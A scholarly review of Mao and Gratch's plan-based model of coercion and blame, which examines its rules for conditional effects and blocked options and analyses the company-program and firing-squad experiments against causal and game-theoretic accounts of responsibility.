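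That test covers more options than Mao and Gratch's, which covers only what the target can do once the order is given. The fracture follows from every way of obeying the order to send two squads, but not from every joint plan, since the lieutenant could have ordered one squad instead. The sergeant could not avoid the fracture but the lieutenant could have, which is roughly what one would expect when one agent forces an outcome on another. The support for unit 1-6 follows from every branch of the tree. If the tree lists everything the troop could do, the lieutenant could not have prevented the support either, and it seems wrong to say that he forced it on anyone. Under C14 and C16, he still counts as having coerced it. A designer could fix this by counting an outcome as coerced only if the coercer could have avoided it.

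### Effects that need a further condition

Some actions have effects that occur only if a condition holds. Mao and Gratch call these conditional effects, with the condition as the antecedent and the resulting effect as the consequent. Suppose the dispatcher orders the courier to cross by the toll bridge, which charges a surcharge for vans over three tonnes. The order forces the crossing and the ordinary toll. Under C18 to C21, how the van came to be overweight determines whether the order also forces the surcharge.

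| The van's weight | Rule | Who coerces the courier to incur the surcharge? |
|---|---|---|
| The van was already too heavy when the order came | C18 | The dispatcher |
| The van was under the limit when the order came | C19 | Nobody, unless something changes |
| The courier then loads extra goods | C20 | Nobody |
| A warehouse robot then loads extra goods | C21 | The dispatcher and the robot |

The reason for C20 is that the target could have done otherwise. The order forced the courier to cross the bridge but not to take on more cargo. Mao and Gratch apply the same rule to marksmen who obey an order to shoot but choose between live bullets and blanks.

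The reasoning fails if the coercer also forces the target to make the condition true. Suppose the dispatcher orders the courier to take the bridge and then, before the courier sets off, orders it to load a heavy crate. The courier has no more choice about the crate than about the bridge. But the courier made the van overweight, so by C20 the dispatcher did not coerce the surcharge. If the dispatcher gives the crate order first, the van is already overweight when the bridge order comes, and by C18 the dispatcher did coerce the surcharge. A dispatcher could therefore escape blame by giving the bridge order first. The obvious repair is to restrict C20 to targets that freely make the condition true.

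C18 has a milder problem. It applies even when the coercer doesn't know about the condition. A dispatcher that thinks the van is empty still counts as forcing the surcharge. This is at least consistent with the full model, where an agent's knowledge and intentions affect how much blame it gets rather than whether it coerced anyone.

### Closing off the other options

A plan tree can show more branches than the agent can use, as with the courier's flooded road. In 2003, Mao and Gratch noted that preconditions can indirectly limit an agent's choices, but they had no rule for this and left it to future work. By 2012, they had four rules. Each gives conditions under which a target already coerced into an abstract action C is also coerced into one particular choice, A.

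- **C22:** From the start, A is the only choice whose preconditions hold, and the target can't make the preconditions of the others true. The original coercer coerces A.
- **C23:** The target makes A executable itself, and A is the only choice it could have made executable. The original coercer coerces A.
- **C24:** A third agent makes A executable, and the target has no other choice. The original coercer and the third agent both coerce A.
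- **C25:** A is executable, and a third agent blocks every other choice in a way that the target can't undo. The original coercer and the third agent both coerce A.

In the courier example, the dispatcher orders the courier to deliver the parcel but doesn't name a route, and the courier reluctantly accepts. At this point the toll is an indefinite effect, so by C17 the dispatcher has not forced it. Then the company that runs the toll bridge locks a gate on the old road, and the courier has no key. The bridge is now the only open route and the courier can't unblock the other one, so by C25 the dispatcher and the bridge company together coerce the courier to go by the bridge. Going by the bridge is a non-decision node whose definite effects include the toll, so by C14 they also coerce the courier to incur it. If the courier had a key, C25 would not apply, and the toll would again be the courier's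 own choice.

C25 makes the bridge company a coercer, which seems right because the company locked the gate to get the toll. But the blocker's motive doesn't matter under C25, so a road crew that closed the old road to repair it would equally be a coercer. The dispatcher also counts as coercing payment of the toll, because of a closure it may not have known about.

Timing also affects who counts as a coercer. In C25, the third agent blocks the other choices after the original coercion has begun. If the bridge company locks the gate the night before, the courier has only one executable choice when the order arrives, so the case falls under C22 and the dispatcher is the only coercer. The company blocks the same road for the same payment in both cases, and only the timing keeps it from counting as a coercer. In their prose, Mao and Gratch say that blocking agents are also coercers, without distinguishing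 by timing, so the formula is probably narrower than they meant.

None of these rules applies to a target that is acting freely. If the courier had decided by itself to visit a customer across the river, the bridge company could lock the gate and collect the toll without coercing anyone. In the plan-based model, blocking options can extend existing coercion but can't start it. This is a gap in the model, because a common way to force someone into a choice is to remove every other option.

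C24 has the opposite fault and seems to count too many agents as coercers. Suppose both crossings are shut and a ferry operator offers to take the van over. The ferry is now the courier's only way to obey. Under C24, the ferry operator and the dispatcher both coerce the courier to take the ferry, although the operator only provided a route where there was none. Mao and Gratch say in prose that such an agent "assists" the coercion, which is easier to accept, but the formula makes no distinction between the two coercers.

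The blocking rules also conflict with C15 and C17. After the company locks the gate, the plan still contains two branches, so "deliver the parcel" remains a decision node. C15 therefore implies that the dispatcher has not coerced the courier to take the bridge, while C25 implies that it has. Each rule applies only if nothing contradicts its conclusion, but the formulas don't specify which rule takes priority. A designer would presumably give priority to the blocking rule, since it uses more information. It would be cleaner to delete the blocked branches first and then apply C12 to C17 to what remains. With the old road deleted, "deliver the parcel" has one choice left. The intersection over one set is the set itself, so the toll becomes definite without a special rule. The observer would still need C25 to identify the company as a coercer.

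This conflict did not arise in Mao and Gratch's experiments because the Java program they used implemented most of their causal rules but not C22 to C25. The program would have treated the old road as a way to avoid the toll even with the gate locked. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether people's judgments of blocked options match these four rules.

### Counting options without weighing them

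Even with the blocking rules, an observer only counts the options that the target could execute. The main weakness of the account is that the observer doesn't consider how bad those options are.

Suppose the sergeant is again under the looser order, "Support unit 1-6", but the road ahead is so dangerous that a single squad sent to scout it would almost certainly die. He sends two squads, and the unit splits. Because all the preconditions for sending one squad held, the fracture is an indefinite effect, and by C17 the lieutenant did not coerce it. Most people, however, would say that the sergeant had no real choice. The verdict would be the same if the only drawback of sending one squad were a five-minute delay. The robbery victim's option of keeping the wallet would count in the same way.

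Other theories of coercion center on how bad the alternative is. According to *Inter-Agent Influence*, which cites Anderson (2023), these theories hold that a coerced agent complies because it wants to avoid the threatened consequence. On that view, an observer can't explain why an agent complied, let alone judge whether someone coerced it, without knowing how bad the alternative would have been.

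The omission is surprising because the plan already gives each effect a utility. In 2003, Mao and Gratch left effects with a utility of zero out of the comparison. In 2012, they used utility to choose which outcomes to investigate, and multiplied it by the degree of responsibility to get the intensity of the blame. But they didn't use it to decide whether the target could reasonably have avoided an outcome.

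An advantage of counting an agent's options, rather than weighing how good they are, is that two observers who disagree about the value of a soldier's life can still agree on which branches of the plan he could have taken. Weighing also needs a limit on how readily it rules out worse options. An agent that chooses sensibly always finds its other options worse than the one it takes, so if being worse were enough to rule an option out, every sensible choice would be coerced.

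The best reply within the model uses preconditions. The designer can give "send one squad" the precondition that the road is safe enough for a squad to survive. On the dangerous road, this precondition is false and the sergeant can't make it true. The lieutenant then coerced the sergeant to send two squads (C22) and to fracture the unit (C14). If a third agent had mined the road after the order, C25 would make that agent a coercer too. Mao and Gratch's existing rules therefore give the answer that most people would want. This answer also fits their remark that what counts is whether the pressure "truly constrains" the freedom to avoid an outcome.

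The rules do not specify how safe an option must be to remain available. One could try to set the limit with utilities, dropping any option that is worse than the best one by more than some amount k. Suppose supporting unit 1-6 has a utility of 20, fracturing the unit −10 and losing a squad −100. Sending two squads fractures the unit, for a total of 10. Sending one squad down the dangerous road loses it, for a total of −80, which is 90 worse. If k is 50, the observer drops that option and the fracture counts as coerced. If k is 100, both options stay and it does not. On a safe road, sending one squad totals 20 and is the better choice by 10. If k is 5, the observer would drop the option of sending two squads and conclude that the lieutenant, who had left the decision open, forced the sergeant to send one. The result depends almost entirely on k, and it is hard to see how k should be chosen.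 The observer would also need to decide whose utilities to use, since the sergeant and the lieutenant may value a squad very differently.

A single limit may be the wrong idea. In Wertheimer's example, the threat of a beating may excuse signing a contract but not committing murder. A precondition attached to one branch can't express this difference, because it is true or false whatever the other branches contain. The limit k can, because it compares the branches, but only if the murder gets a large enough negative number for the agent who would commit it.

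Putting acceptability into preconditions also creates a practical problem, because planning programs use preconditions to determine what an agent can do. If the designer marks a dangerous route as impossible, the sergeant's planner will never select it, even when every other route is worse. The designer would need one list of options for planning and another for judging coercion.

The reply also leaves out where the danger came from. The enemy may have mined the road before anyone gave an order, or the lieutenant may have made it known that he will punish any sergeant who sends only one squad. Either way, sending one squad is a very bad option, and under C22 the lieutenant forced the fracture. But in the second case he made the option bad to get his way, while in the first he may have given an ordinary order in a dangerous place. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to compare the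 sergeant's position with what it would have been without the lieutenant's interference, and the plan-based model has no baseline for that comparison.

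## Whether people judge coercion the same way in the company program experiment

Mao and Gratch want their model to agree with everyday judgment, so some doubts about its rules can be settled only by asking people. One such doubt is whether most people would say that a subordinate who obeys without protest was coerced. Mao and Gratch surveyed 48 computer science graduate students and staff at the University of Southern California, using short stories about a company that harms the environment.

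### Four versions of one story

The philosopher Joshua Knobe published the original story in 2003, and researchers who study how ordinary people judge actions have discussed it a great deal since. The chairman of a company approves a new program that will raise profits, his vice president carries it out, and the environment suffers. Mao and Gratch wrote four versions:

- No warning: the vice president asks to start the program and reports that an investigation found no harm to the environment. The chairman answers, "Very well."
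- Plain order: the vice president warns that the program will harm the environment. The chairman replies that he only wants to make as much profit as he can, and tells her to start it. She says "Ok" and does so.
- Rejected alternative: she gives the same warning and proposes another program, which would earn less but do no harm. The chairman replies as before, and she starts the original program.
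- Free choice: she describes a simple and a complex way of running the program. Both would raise profits equally, but the simple way would harm the environment. The chairman tells her to start it "either way", and she picks the simple one.

Twelve people read all four versions and the other 36 read two each, so each version had 30 readers. For each question they chose between two answers, usually yes and no, rated their confidence, and circled the numbered lines of the story they had relied on. They then scored how much blame each character deserved, from 1 ("little") to 6 ("lots"). The no-warning version has no question about coercion, because the chairman only agrees to a request.

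### Coerced acts and coerced outcomes

| Version | Did the chairman coerce the vice president to... | Model's answer | People: yes | People: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | start the program? | Yes | 22 | 8 |
| Rejected alternative | start the program? | Yes | 29 | 1 |
| Rejected alternative | harm the environment? | Yes | 21 | 9 |
| Free choice | increase profits? | Yes | 21 | 9 |
| Free choice | choose the simple way? | No | 5 | 25 |
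| Free choice | harm the environment? | No | 5 | 25 |

The majority agreed with the model on all six questions, although the wording of the first may have helped. The vice president in the plain order obeys without objecting, much as Lopez did, so this version tests whether obedience is enough for coercion. But the question asks whether she is coerced "(i.e. by the obligation of obeying the chairman)", which gave people the model's own reason for calling the case coercion. Fewer might have said yes without that note. About half of those who said no pointed to her "Ok", and Mao and Gratch infer that these people expected her to negotiate before giving in.

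When she did propose something else, 29 of 30 said that the chairman coerced her into starting the program, and this question did not include the note. Her objection therefore seems to matter to people, perhaps more than the rise from 22 to 29 suggests.

The answers about harm fit the model less well. In the rejected-alternative version, starting the program is a primitive action, and in the model, coercing a primitive action coerces all its effects. Anyone who says yes about the program should therefore say yes about the harm. Only 21 of the 30 people said yes about the harm, so at least eight thought that the chairman forced her to start the program but not to harm the environment. Mao and Gratch note this reluctance but don't explain it.

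One possible explanation is that people think a coercer forces someone to do only what he demands. The chairman demanded profit, and the environmental damage was a side effect. Another is that people thought an order from the chairman was enough to excuse starting a program but not enough to excuse harming the environment. That would fit Wertheimer's example of the contract and the murder. Asking participants whether the chairman also coerced her to raise profits in this version would have helped separate the two explanations, since he did demand profits.

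The participants separated the act from its outcome, but the model does so only when the target has another way to obey, and here she had none. The plain-order version can't show whether people also separate them when the target hasn't objected, because it has no question about coerced harm.

The model's predictions match people's judgments much better when the vice president has a choice. The number of people who said that the chairman coerced the harm fell from 21 to 5 when she had one, which is the experiment's best evidence that remaining options affect how people judge outcomes. But she also objects in only one of the two versions, and the chairman's "either way" explicitly permits the harmless option. A cleaner comparison would have her object in both versions and leave out the permission. The harmless option was also as profitable as the harmful one, so the experiment provides no evidence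 about options that are open but have a serious drawback, like the sergeant's dangerous road.

Nine people in the free-choice version denied that the chairman coerced her to raise profits, even though both ways of running the program would raise them. Mao and Gratch suggest that these people considered raising profits part of her job and assumed she was willing. Their answers support the objection that the rule ignores what the target already wanted. People also assumed she was willing in the no-warning version, where many cited the promised profits as evidence that she wanted the program.

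In the model, the evidence of willingness is mainly what agents say to each other, but the participants also inferred it from an agent's job. This inference would be even easier to make about a software agent with a known goal. An observer who assumed that a courier program's goal is to deliver parcels would no longer count most of its routine deliveries as coerced.

### What the two measures of fit show

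Mao and Gratch summarise the agreement between the model's answers and people's answers with the kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance:

K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of answers on which the model and a person agree, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa across people was 0.732, which is within the 0.6 to 0.8 range for substantial agreement on the scale Mao and Gratch use.

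The published counts allow a rough check of the reported average kappa. The four questionnaires contain 17 questions that aren't about blame. People gave 510 answers to these, and 446 match the model's, so P(A) is 0.875. The model's answer is yes for 65% of the questions, and 62% of people's answers were yes. (This counts "alternative program" as a no on the one question that offered a choice of two programs.) Random answers at those rates would match 53.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or about 0.73, which is very close to the reported average.

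Only six of the 17 questions concern coercion, and the fit is worse on those:

| Questions | Answers matching the model | Kappa from pooled counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion (6) | 143 of 180 (79%) | 0.57 |
| Knowledge, desire and intention (11) | 303 of 330 (92%) | 0.82 |
| All (17) | 446 of 510 (87%) | 0.73 |

On the same scale, agreement about coercion is just below "substantial." The overall figure is higher because it includes easy questions. For example, all 30 people said that a chairman who orders a program intends to start it.

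The other measure, accuracy, tests whether people relied on the same evidence as the model's rules. For each question, a line of the story counts as a match if both the rule and the person used it, or if neither did. A rule's accuracy is the share of matches across all people and lines. The average was 0.85 for all 17 questions, but about 0.78 for the six on coercion. The lowest of those was 0.71, for the question about being coerced to raise profits. Mao and Gratch attribute several low scores to people not circling the line that described what the program would do. The model needs that line to connect the act to its effect, but people may have thought it too obvious to mention.

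Unlike kappa, accuracy has no correction for chance, and it counts a line as a match when neither the person nor the rule uses it. In the plain-order version, the rule uses one line out of six to conclude that the chairman knew about the harm. Someone who circled nothing would match it on the other five and score 0.83. People clearly did better on that question, scoring 0.92, but an average of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds.

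### Who got the blame

| Version | Mean blame: chairman | Mean blame: vice president | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice president, low |
| Plain order | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman, low |
| Rejected alternative | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman, low |
| Free choice | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice president, high |

In each version, the model blames the character whom people blamed more. Tomai and Forbus object that it assigns no blame to the other character, whereas people assigned some, and that its degrees of blame are wrong. People gave the chairman who gives the order 5.63, the highest score in the experiment, but the model assigns him a low degree because it infers that he did not intend the harm. It assigns the same degree to the vice president who did not know that the program was harmful.

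The vice president who objected got a little less blame than the one who simply obeyed (3.23 against 3.77). This is the expected result if stronger coercion reduces blame, but Tomai and Forbus suspect that her visible effort to prevent the harm also played a part. The published table doesn't show how much individual scores varied, so it is hard to know how seriously to take a difference of about half a point.

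In *Plenty of Blame to Go Around* (2007), Tomai and Forbus used these eight averages to test their own graded model, which ranks people by responsibility instead of picking one culprit. The model ranked 23 of the 28 pairs of characters correctly, left four undecided and got one wrong. Following Shaver, Tomai and Forbus had assumed that someone who knowingly does harm under coercion is more responsible than someone who doesn't know about the harm. But people gave less blame to the vice president who knew, objected and was overruled than to the one who had no warning.

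In 2008 they stopped ranking coerced agents against ignorant ones, which removed the mistake but also three correct rankings. They also added a rule that the source of false information has more control over the result than those who hear it, which correctly ranked the two characters in the no-warning version. The new model ranked 21 pairs, all correctly, and left seven undecided. This is weak evidence for the model because they had already seen the scores when they revised it. Predicting blame in new stories would be a stronger test.

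### How hard a test it was

Mao and Gratch used the model's rules to guide the stories they wrote. If a rule treated a remark as evidence of coercion, they could add a line containing it and ask about the result. This is a sensible way to check rules one at a time, but it mostly produces cases the rules were designed to handle. None of the stories includes a robber, a threatened penalty or a third party who blocks an option. They also omit a case the rules handle badly, in which a boss orders exactly what a subordinate has just proposed.

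The researchers also translated every line into the model's notation themselves, so the software did not have to infer from the text what choices the vice president had. For example, they encoded the program as a primitive action in the rejected-alternative version and as a decision node in the free-choice version.

The sample was small. A result of 21 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%, assuming a random sample of the population of interest. Young computer scientists at an American university may find it easier to imagine arguing with a chairman than soldiers or factory workers would.

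Later research has not settled these questions, partly because researchers have tended to study responsibility or causation instead of coercion. Yu, Kong and colleagues, including Mao, adapted the company story to test 32 language models in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026). Two social psychologists supplied the human judgments. They gave the same label 86.8% of the time, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the psychologists' labels 58% of the time.

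The test includes 72 stories about chains of command in each of two languages, but it can't show whether the psychologists would call an obedient subordinate coerced. Yu and colleagues asked only about responsibility and blame. They decided how voluntary each character's conduct was when they wrote the stories, and they counted obedience to authority as a constraint even without a threat. They also varied whether a character had the practical ability to prevent the outcome. They keep this ability separate from voluntariness because an agent under orders may still have alternatives, which is close to the distinction between coerced acts and coerced outcomes.

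Another line of research goes back to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and includes *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*. It looks at how much agency people feel while following orders, but an observer may judge them quite differently.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines a case closer to software agents. People judged how far a human user and an AI system had each caused an outcome. They saw the human as the main cause when the AI had little agency, and the AI as the main cause when it had more. This resembles the shift of blame to the vice president once she could choose. But the study also suggests that people may hold someone who instructs an AI more responsible than someone who instructs a human, because they see the AI as operating under human oversight. If so, people's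 judgments about the vice president may not apply to a courier program that takes orders from a dispatcher.

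## How coercion shifts responsibility in the firing squad

The model assigned blame in the company stories using a short algorithm that applies the coercion rules to decide whom to hold responsible, which is their main use. Mao and Gratch tested the algorithm separately on stories about a firing squad, comparing it with three other models that have no notion of coercion.

### From the performer up to the authority

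The algorithm needs the conversation, the plan, a list of the actions that agents carried out, and one outcome to explain. It applies the rules for conversations and plans, and then goes through these steps for each action:

1. If the action caused the outcome, or its performer intended it to, the performer is the primary responsible agent. Agents who helped by making a precondition true are secondary.
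2. If the authority over the action coerced the performer to bring about the outcome, the authority replaces the performer as primary responsible agent, and the algorithm moves up to the parent action in the plan tree.
3. Step 2 repeats until the algorithm reaches an action where it finds no such coercion, or the top of the tree.
4. The degree of responsibility is high if the primary responsible agent intended the outcome, low if the observer believes that it did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear.

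In the sergeant's case, the question is who is responsible for the fracture of the unit. Lopez moved the two squads forward, so responsibility starts with him. His sergeant coerced him to fracture the unit, which moves responsibility to the sergeant. One level up, the lieutenant coerced the sergeant to "send two squads", which moves it to the lieutenant. Nobody ordered the lieutenant to perform the top-level task, "support unit 1-6", so responsibility stays with him. By rule C5 he intended the fracture, so his degree of responsibility is high. Under the looser order to support unit 1-6 by either route, responsibility would have stayed with the sergeant.

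The degree of blame is the less reliable part of the verdict. The chairman in the rejected-alternative story overruled his subordinate much as the lieutenant did, yet he gets a low degree. He had announced that he only wanted profit, and under rule C8, any effect that plays no part in reaching an agent's known goal counts as an unintended side effect. The lieutenant never stated his goal. If he had said that he wanted to reinforce unit 1-6, C8 would have supported a low degree while C5 still supported a high one. A superior could apparently reduce its blame by stating a respectable goal first.

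The sergeant ends up with no responsibility, primary or secondary, although he passed the order on. It is less clear whether Lopez has secondary responsibility. In Mao and Gratch's appendix, the actions that make someone a secondary responsible agent include the harmful action itself, which would keep Lopez on the list, but in their prose, the list covers only other agents. Either way, neither man keeps any primary responsibility. Obedience is enough for coercion under D9, so any subordinate who accepts an order that can be obeyed in only one way also loses primary responsibility.

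Step 2 also checks for coercers only among authorities. The toll-bridge company that locked the gate on the old road counts as a coercer under C25, but it has no authority over the courier's trip, and it blocked a route instead of opening one. The algorithm therefore classifies it as neither primary nor secondary and assigns all the blame for the toll to the dispatcher. Checking for coercers with or without authority would fix this.

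### Responsibility as difference-making

Two of the rival models are the simple ones that blame whoever directly produced the outcome or whoever has the highest authority. The third comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They describe a situation with variables and structural equations, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. An action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it, either as things stand or after some other facts have changed. If k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the action, then

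degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An action that is not a cause has degree 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one of the winner's six voters could change the result by switching, so each of them has degree 1.

Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whatever the agent knew. Blame depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible:

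degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Before firing, each marksman thinks any of the ten rifles is equally likely to have the live bullets. His blame is his expected degree of responsibility, which is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks would have full responsibility and no blame.

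These definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions by design, though Chockler and Halpern say that moral judgments need both. In their example, Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done. The coercion rules depend on both factors, because D9 and D10 check what the target intended and C15 to C17 check its alternatives. In a causal model, the equation that makes a marksman shoot when his commander orders it has the same form as the one that makes a rifle fire when someone pulls the trigger. The marksman's equation would be the same if he were eager to obey, or if the commander had merely asked.

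Mao and Gratch add a practical objection. Every order, refusal and counter-proposal would need its own variable, and someone would have to write equations connecting them. Conversations vary so much in content and sequence that this quickly becomes difficult.

### Four stories about an execution

The second experiment had 27 participants, again staff and graduate students at the University of Southern California. Mao and Gratch started from the story of the ten marksmen and wrote three variants with a commander:

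- No commander: the original story.
- Order: the commander orders the marksmen to shoot, and they do. Nobody knows who has the live bullets.
- Refused order: as before, but the marksmen first refuse, and the commander insists.
- Free choice: the commander orders them to shoot, but each marksman chooses between live bullets and blanks without knowing what the others have. By tradition, the prisoner goes free if everyone chooses blanks. He dies.

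Participants said who physically caused the death, who was responsible and who deserved blame. They chose from fixed categories, such as the commander alone or the commander and all the marksmen. The table compares each model's answer on blame with the most common human answer.

| Story | Simple cause | Simple authority | Causal model (Chockler and Halpern) | Plan-based model | Most common answer |
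|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | Marksman with live bullets | No answer | All marksmen | All marksmen | All marksmen |
| Order | Marksman with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all marksmen | Commander | Commander |
| Refused order | Marksman with live bullets | Commander | Commander and all marksmen | Commander | Commander |
| Free choice | Marksmen with live bullets | Commander | Depends on the context | Marksmen with live bullets | Marksmen with live bullets, alone or with the commander |

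In the plan-based model, when there is no commander, the ten shots match a team plan whose goal is the prisoner's death. The observer infers that all ten men intended to kill him, and step 1 of the algorithm treats the nine who fired blanks as having tried and failed. In the next two stories, the live bullets were already in the rifle when the order came, so the commander coerced the death as well as the shooting. In the last story, the marksmen loaded the live bullets themselves, so the commander coerced only the shooting.

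In the story without a commander, 19 people blamed all the marksmen, three blamed only the one with live bullets, and five blamed nobody. In the last story, the two most common answers were statistically indistinguishable, and Mao and Gratch gave a partial match to any model that predicted one of them. On their count, the plan-based model has three matches and a partial one, the simple authority model two matches, the causal model one, and the simple cause model only a partial match.

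### How much the comparison shows

The causal model did badly partly because of how Mao and Gratch turned its numbers into categories. In the story with the order, nobody would have shot without the commander, so his degree of responsibility is 1 in all ten situations, and his degree of blame is also 1. Each marksman's degree of blame is still 1/10. Mao and Gratch counted everyone with any blame, so the model's answer was "commander and all marksmen". If they had picked whoever had the most blame, the answer would have been the commander in both stories where the order left no choice of bullets, and all ten marksmen in the story without a commander. The model would then have matched the first three stories, as the plan-based model did.

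We can also fill in the model's missing answer for the last story. The model's equations are deterministic, so they can't represent the marksmen's free choices directly, and the person who writes the model has to specify who loaded what as part of the background. Mao and Gratch fairly object that the model then doesn't reason about the choice at all. If three marksmen loaded live bullets, the death would have depended on any one of them only if the other two had loaded blanks, so each has degree of responsibility 1/3. The commander has degree 1, because nobody would have fired without his order. If we count everyone with some blame, the answer is the commander and the marksmen with live bullets, whichever rifles were live. That is one of the two most common answers, so it would have earned a partial match.

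No single rule for interpreting the blame numbers improves the causal model's results in every story. Choosing whoever has the most blame corrected its results in the middle two stories, but would usually pick only the commander in the last one. The plan-based model therefore does have an advantage, but it is smaller than the table suggests and comes mainly from the free-choice story.

In the second and third stories, the commander orders the squad to shoot, and no marksman knows whether he will kill anyone. In the last story, the marksmen have a choice, and any who load live bullets know that they have them. People may have blamed these marksmen more because they had a choice, as in the plan-based model, or because they knew what their shots could do. A fifth story, in which the commander tells one marksman that his rifle is the live one and orders him to fire, would separate these explanations.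 Under the plan-based model, the commander would still bear all the primary responsibility, but under the causal model, the marksman's blame would rise from 1/10 to 1.

A larger share of people blamed the commander when the marksmen had refused first. Mao and Gratch interpret this as people perceiving stronger coercion. But their algorithm assigns the commander the same high degree of blame in both stories because it treats coercion as either present or absent. The causal model also gives the same numbers in both because it does not represent the refusal.

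The causal model lets a modeller exclude contingencies that seem unreasonable, such as a perfectly accurate thrower missing the target, and this could partly stand in for coercion. Mao and Gratch note that, under a later version of this restriction, only the commander is responsible for the death, presumably because a marksman ignoring the order no longer counts as a possibility. They add that the blame stays the same. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of blame as expected responsibility, because a marksman who has no responsibility in any of the ten situations has an expected responsibility of zero. The restricted model would then agree with most people about both orders. But the modeller would have assumed in advance that disobedience was out of the question, when the coercion rules are supposed to determine whether it was.

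An execution is also an unusual setting, because some people may think that shooting the prisoner was legitimate. The sample is small too, and the 95% confidence interval for 19 people out of 27 is about 52% to 84%, assuming random sampling.

### Taking over the blame or sharing it

The algorithm assigns all the primary responsibility to the coercer, although the attribution theory behind it doesn't require this. According to Mao and Gratch's summary of the theory, coercion may deflect "some or all" of the responsibility, depending on how strong it is. They also acknowledge that participants tended to divide the blame. Some participants explained that the marksmen had made a group decision and should be collectively responsible.

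People's answers may depend on the response format. On the six-point scales in the company stories, participants gave the vice president a fair amount of blame even when she was acting on an order. In the firing-squad stories, where they had to choose a category, most blamed the commander alone. Some of them may have thought the marksmen deserved a little blame, but not enough to choose the category that included them. The stories also differ, so we can't tell from these two experiments how much of the contrast comes from the format.

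The causal model represents shared blame more naturally. It can assign different amounts of blame to several agents, and these need not add up to 1. The commander's 1 and the ten marksmen's 1/10 each add up to 2. But the model can also make individual blame too small. In a squad of a hundred with one live rifle, each marksman's blame would fall to 1/100, although each still fired at a man whom he might kill. The plan-based model would assign all hundred a high degree of blame because they all intended the death. The experiment can't show which model is closer to people's views, because participants were asked only who deserved blame, and both models blame the same people.

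A survey alone is also not a fair test of the causal model. Mao and Gratch themselves class the model as normative, and its uses include checking hardware and software designs. A component has degree of responsibility 1 if its failure alone would change the result, which is useful to know in a system meant to tolerate faults. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) also cites evidence that the degree of responsibility qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. That evidence is compatible with the model's failure on orders, which it was never meant to represent.

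Tomai and Forbus show that a model can account for coercion and still divide responsibility among agents. They put each agent into one of four groups, from least to most responsible: those who caused the harm without foreseeing it, those who foresaw it but did not intend it, those who intended it under coercion, and those who intended it freely. Coercion moves an agent down one group but leaves it partly responsible, and stronger coercion lowers its responsibility further within that group. The coercer's responsibility depends on what the coercer intended.

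Tomai and Forbus also hold a superior partly responsible for harm he did not coerce if he knew it might happen and did not use his authority to stop it. They did not test their rules on the firing squad, but this rule seems to fit the free-choice story well. The commander knows that some of his men may load live bullets, and lets them choose. He would share responsibility with those who did, but would have less than they do because he did not know what they intended. Participants were split on whether to include the commander. This rule gives a reason for including him, whereas the plan-based model has to treat everyone who did so as mistaken.

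### Later models of responsibility

More recent work has refined how responsibility is shared but has not added a test for coercion. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses structural equations to define intention, which such a test would need. It also considers fishermen who together leave nothing to catch. As a group they have a degree of blame close to 1, since they could have agreed to fish less. The paper leaves open how to divide this blame among them, but suggests Chockler and Halpern's measure. The same problem arises for the squad in the free-choice story, because the ten men could have saved the prisoner by all loading blanks, but none could be sure of saving him by acting alone.

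*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) treats the original ten marksmen as players in a game in which Nature chooses who gets the live bullets. Because nobody knows whom Nature chose, only the whole squad has a strategy that is certain to spare the prisoner. Each marksman therefore gets 1/10 of the responsibility that depends on having such a strategy, while the one with live bullets has all the causal responsibility. The numbers match Chockler and Halpern's, but here each tenth is an equal share of the squad's ability to guarantee that the prisoner is spared. The example has no commander, and adding one whose orders a marksman could refuse would still leave him the option of holding his fire.

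*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* shows the same difficulty more clearly. It defines an agent as actively responsible for an outcome if the agent's actions guarantee that outcome whatever the others do, and it treats every plan open to the other agents as possible. If the marksmen can physically hold their fire, the commander's order guarantees nothing, so he is not actively responsible for the death. The marksman with live bullets is actively responsible, at least causally. A stricter version also requires the agent to know what its action will do, which clears the marksman too, since he does not know that his shot will kill. The plan-based model was built to capture how an order can make disobedience unrealistic without making it impossible, and these definitions leave that out. They are meant to help agents choose plans that will not make them responsible for harm, and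 they deliberately leave moral responsibility aside.

Psychologists have meanwhile built models that infer an agent's intentions from its movements. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (2023), showed people animations in which a red agent has ten moves to reach a star and a blue agent can push or pull boxes to help or hinder it. Their model infers what blue intended, and then removes blue and simulates whether red would still have succeeded. It predicts blue's responsibility as a weighted sum of the two:

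responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual difference

In the first experiment, the predictions correlated with people's average judgments at 0.94, compared with 0.84 for intention alone and 0.82 for the counterfactual alone. Wu and colleagues also propose that red's responsibility falls as blue's rises, so responsibility can shift gradually from one agent to another.

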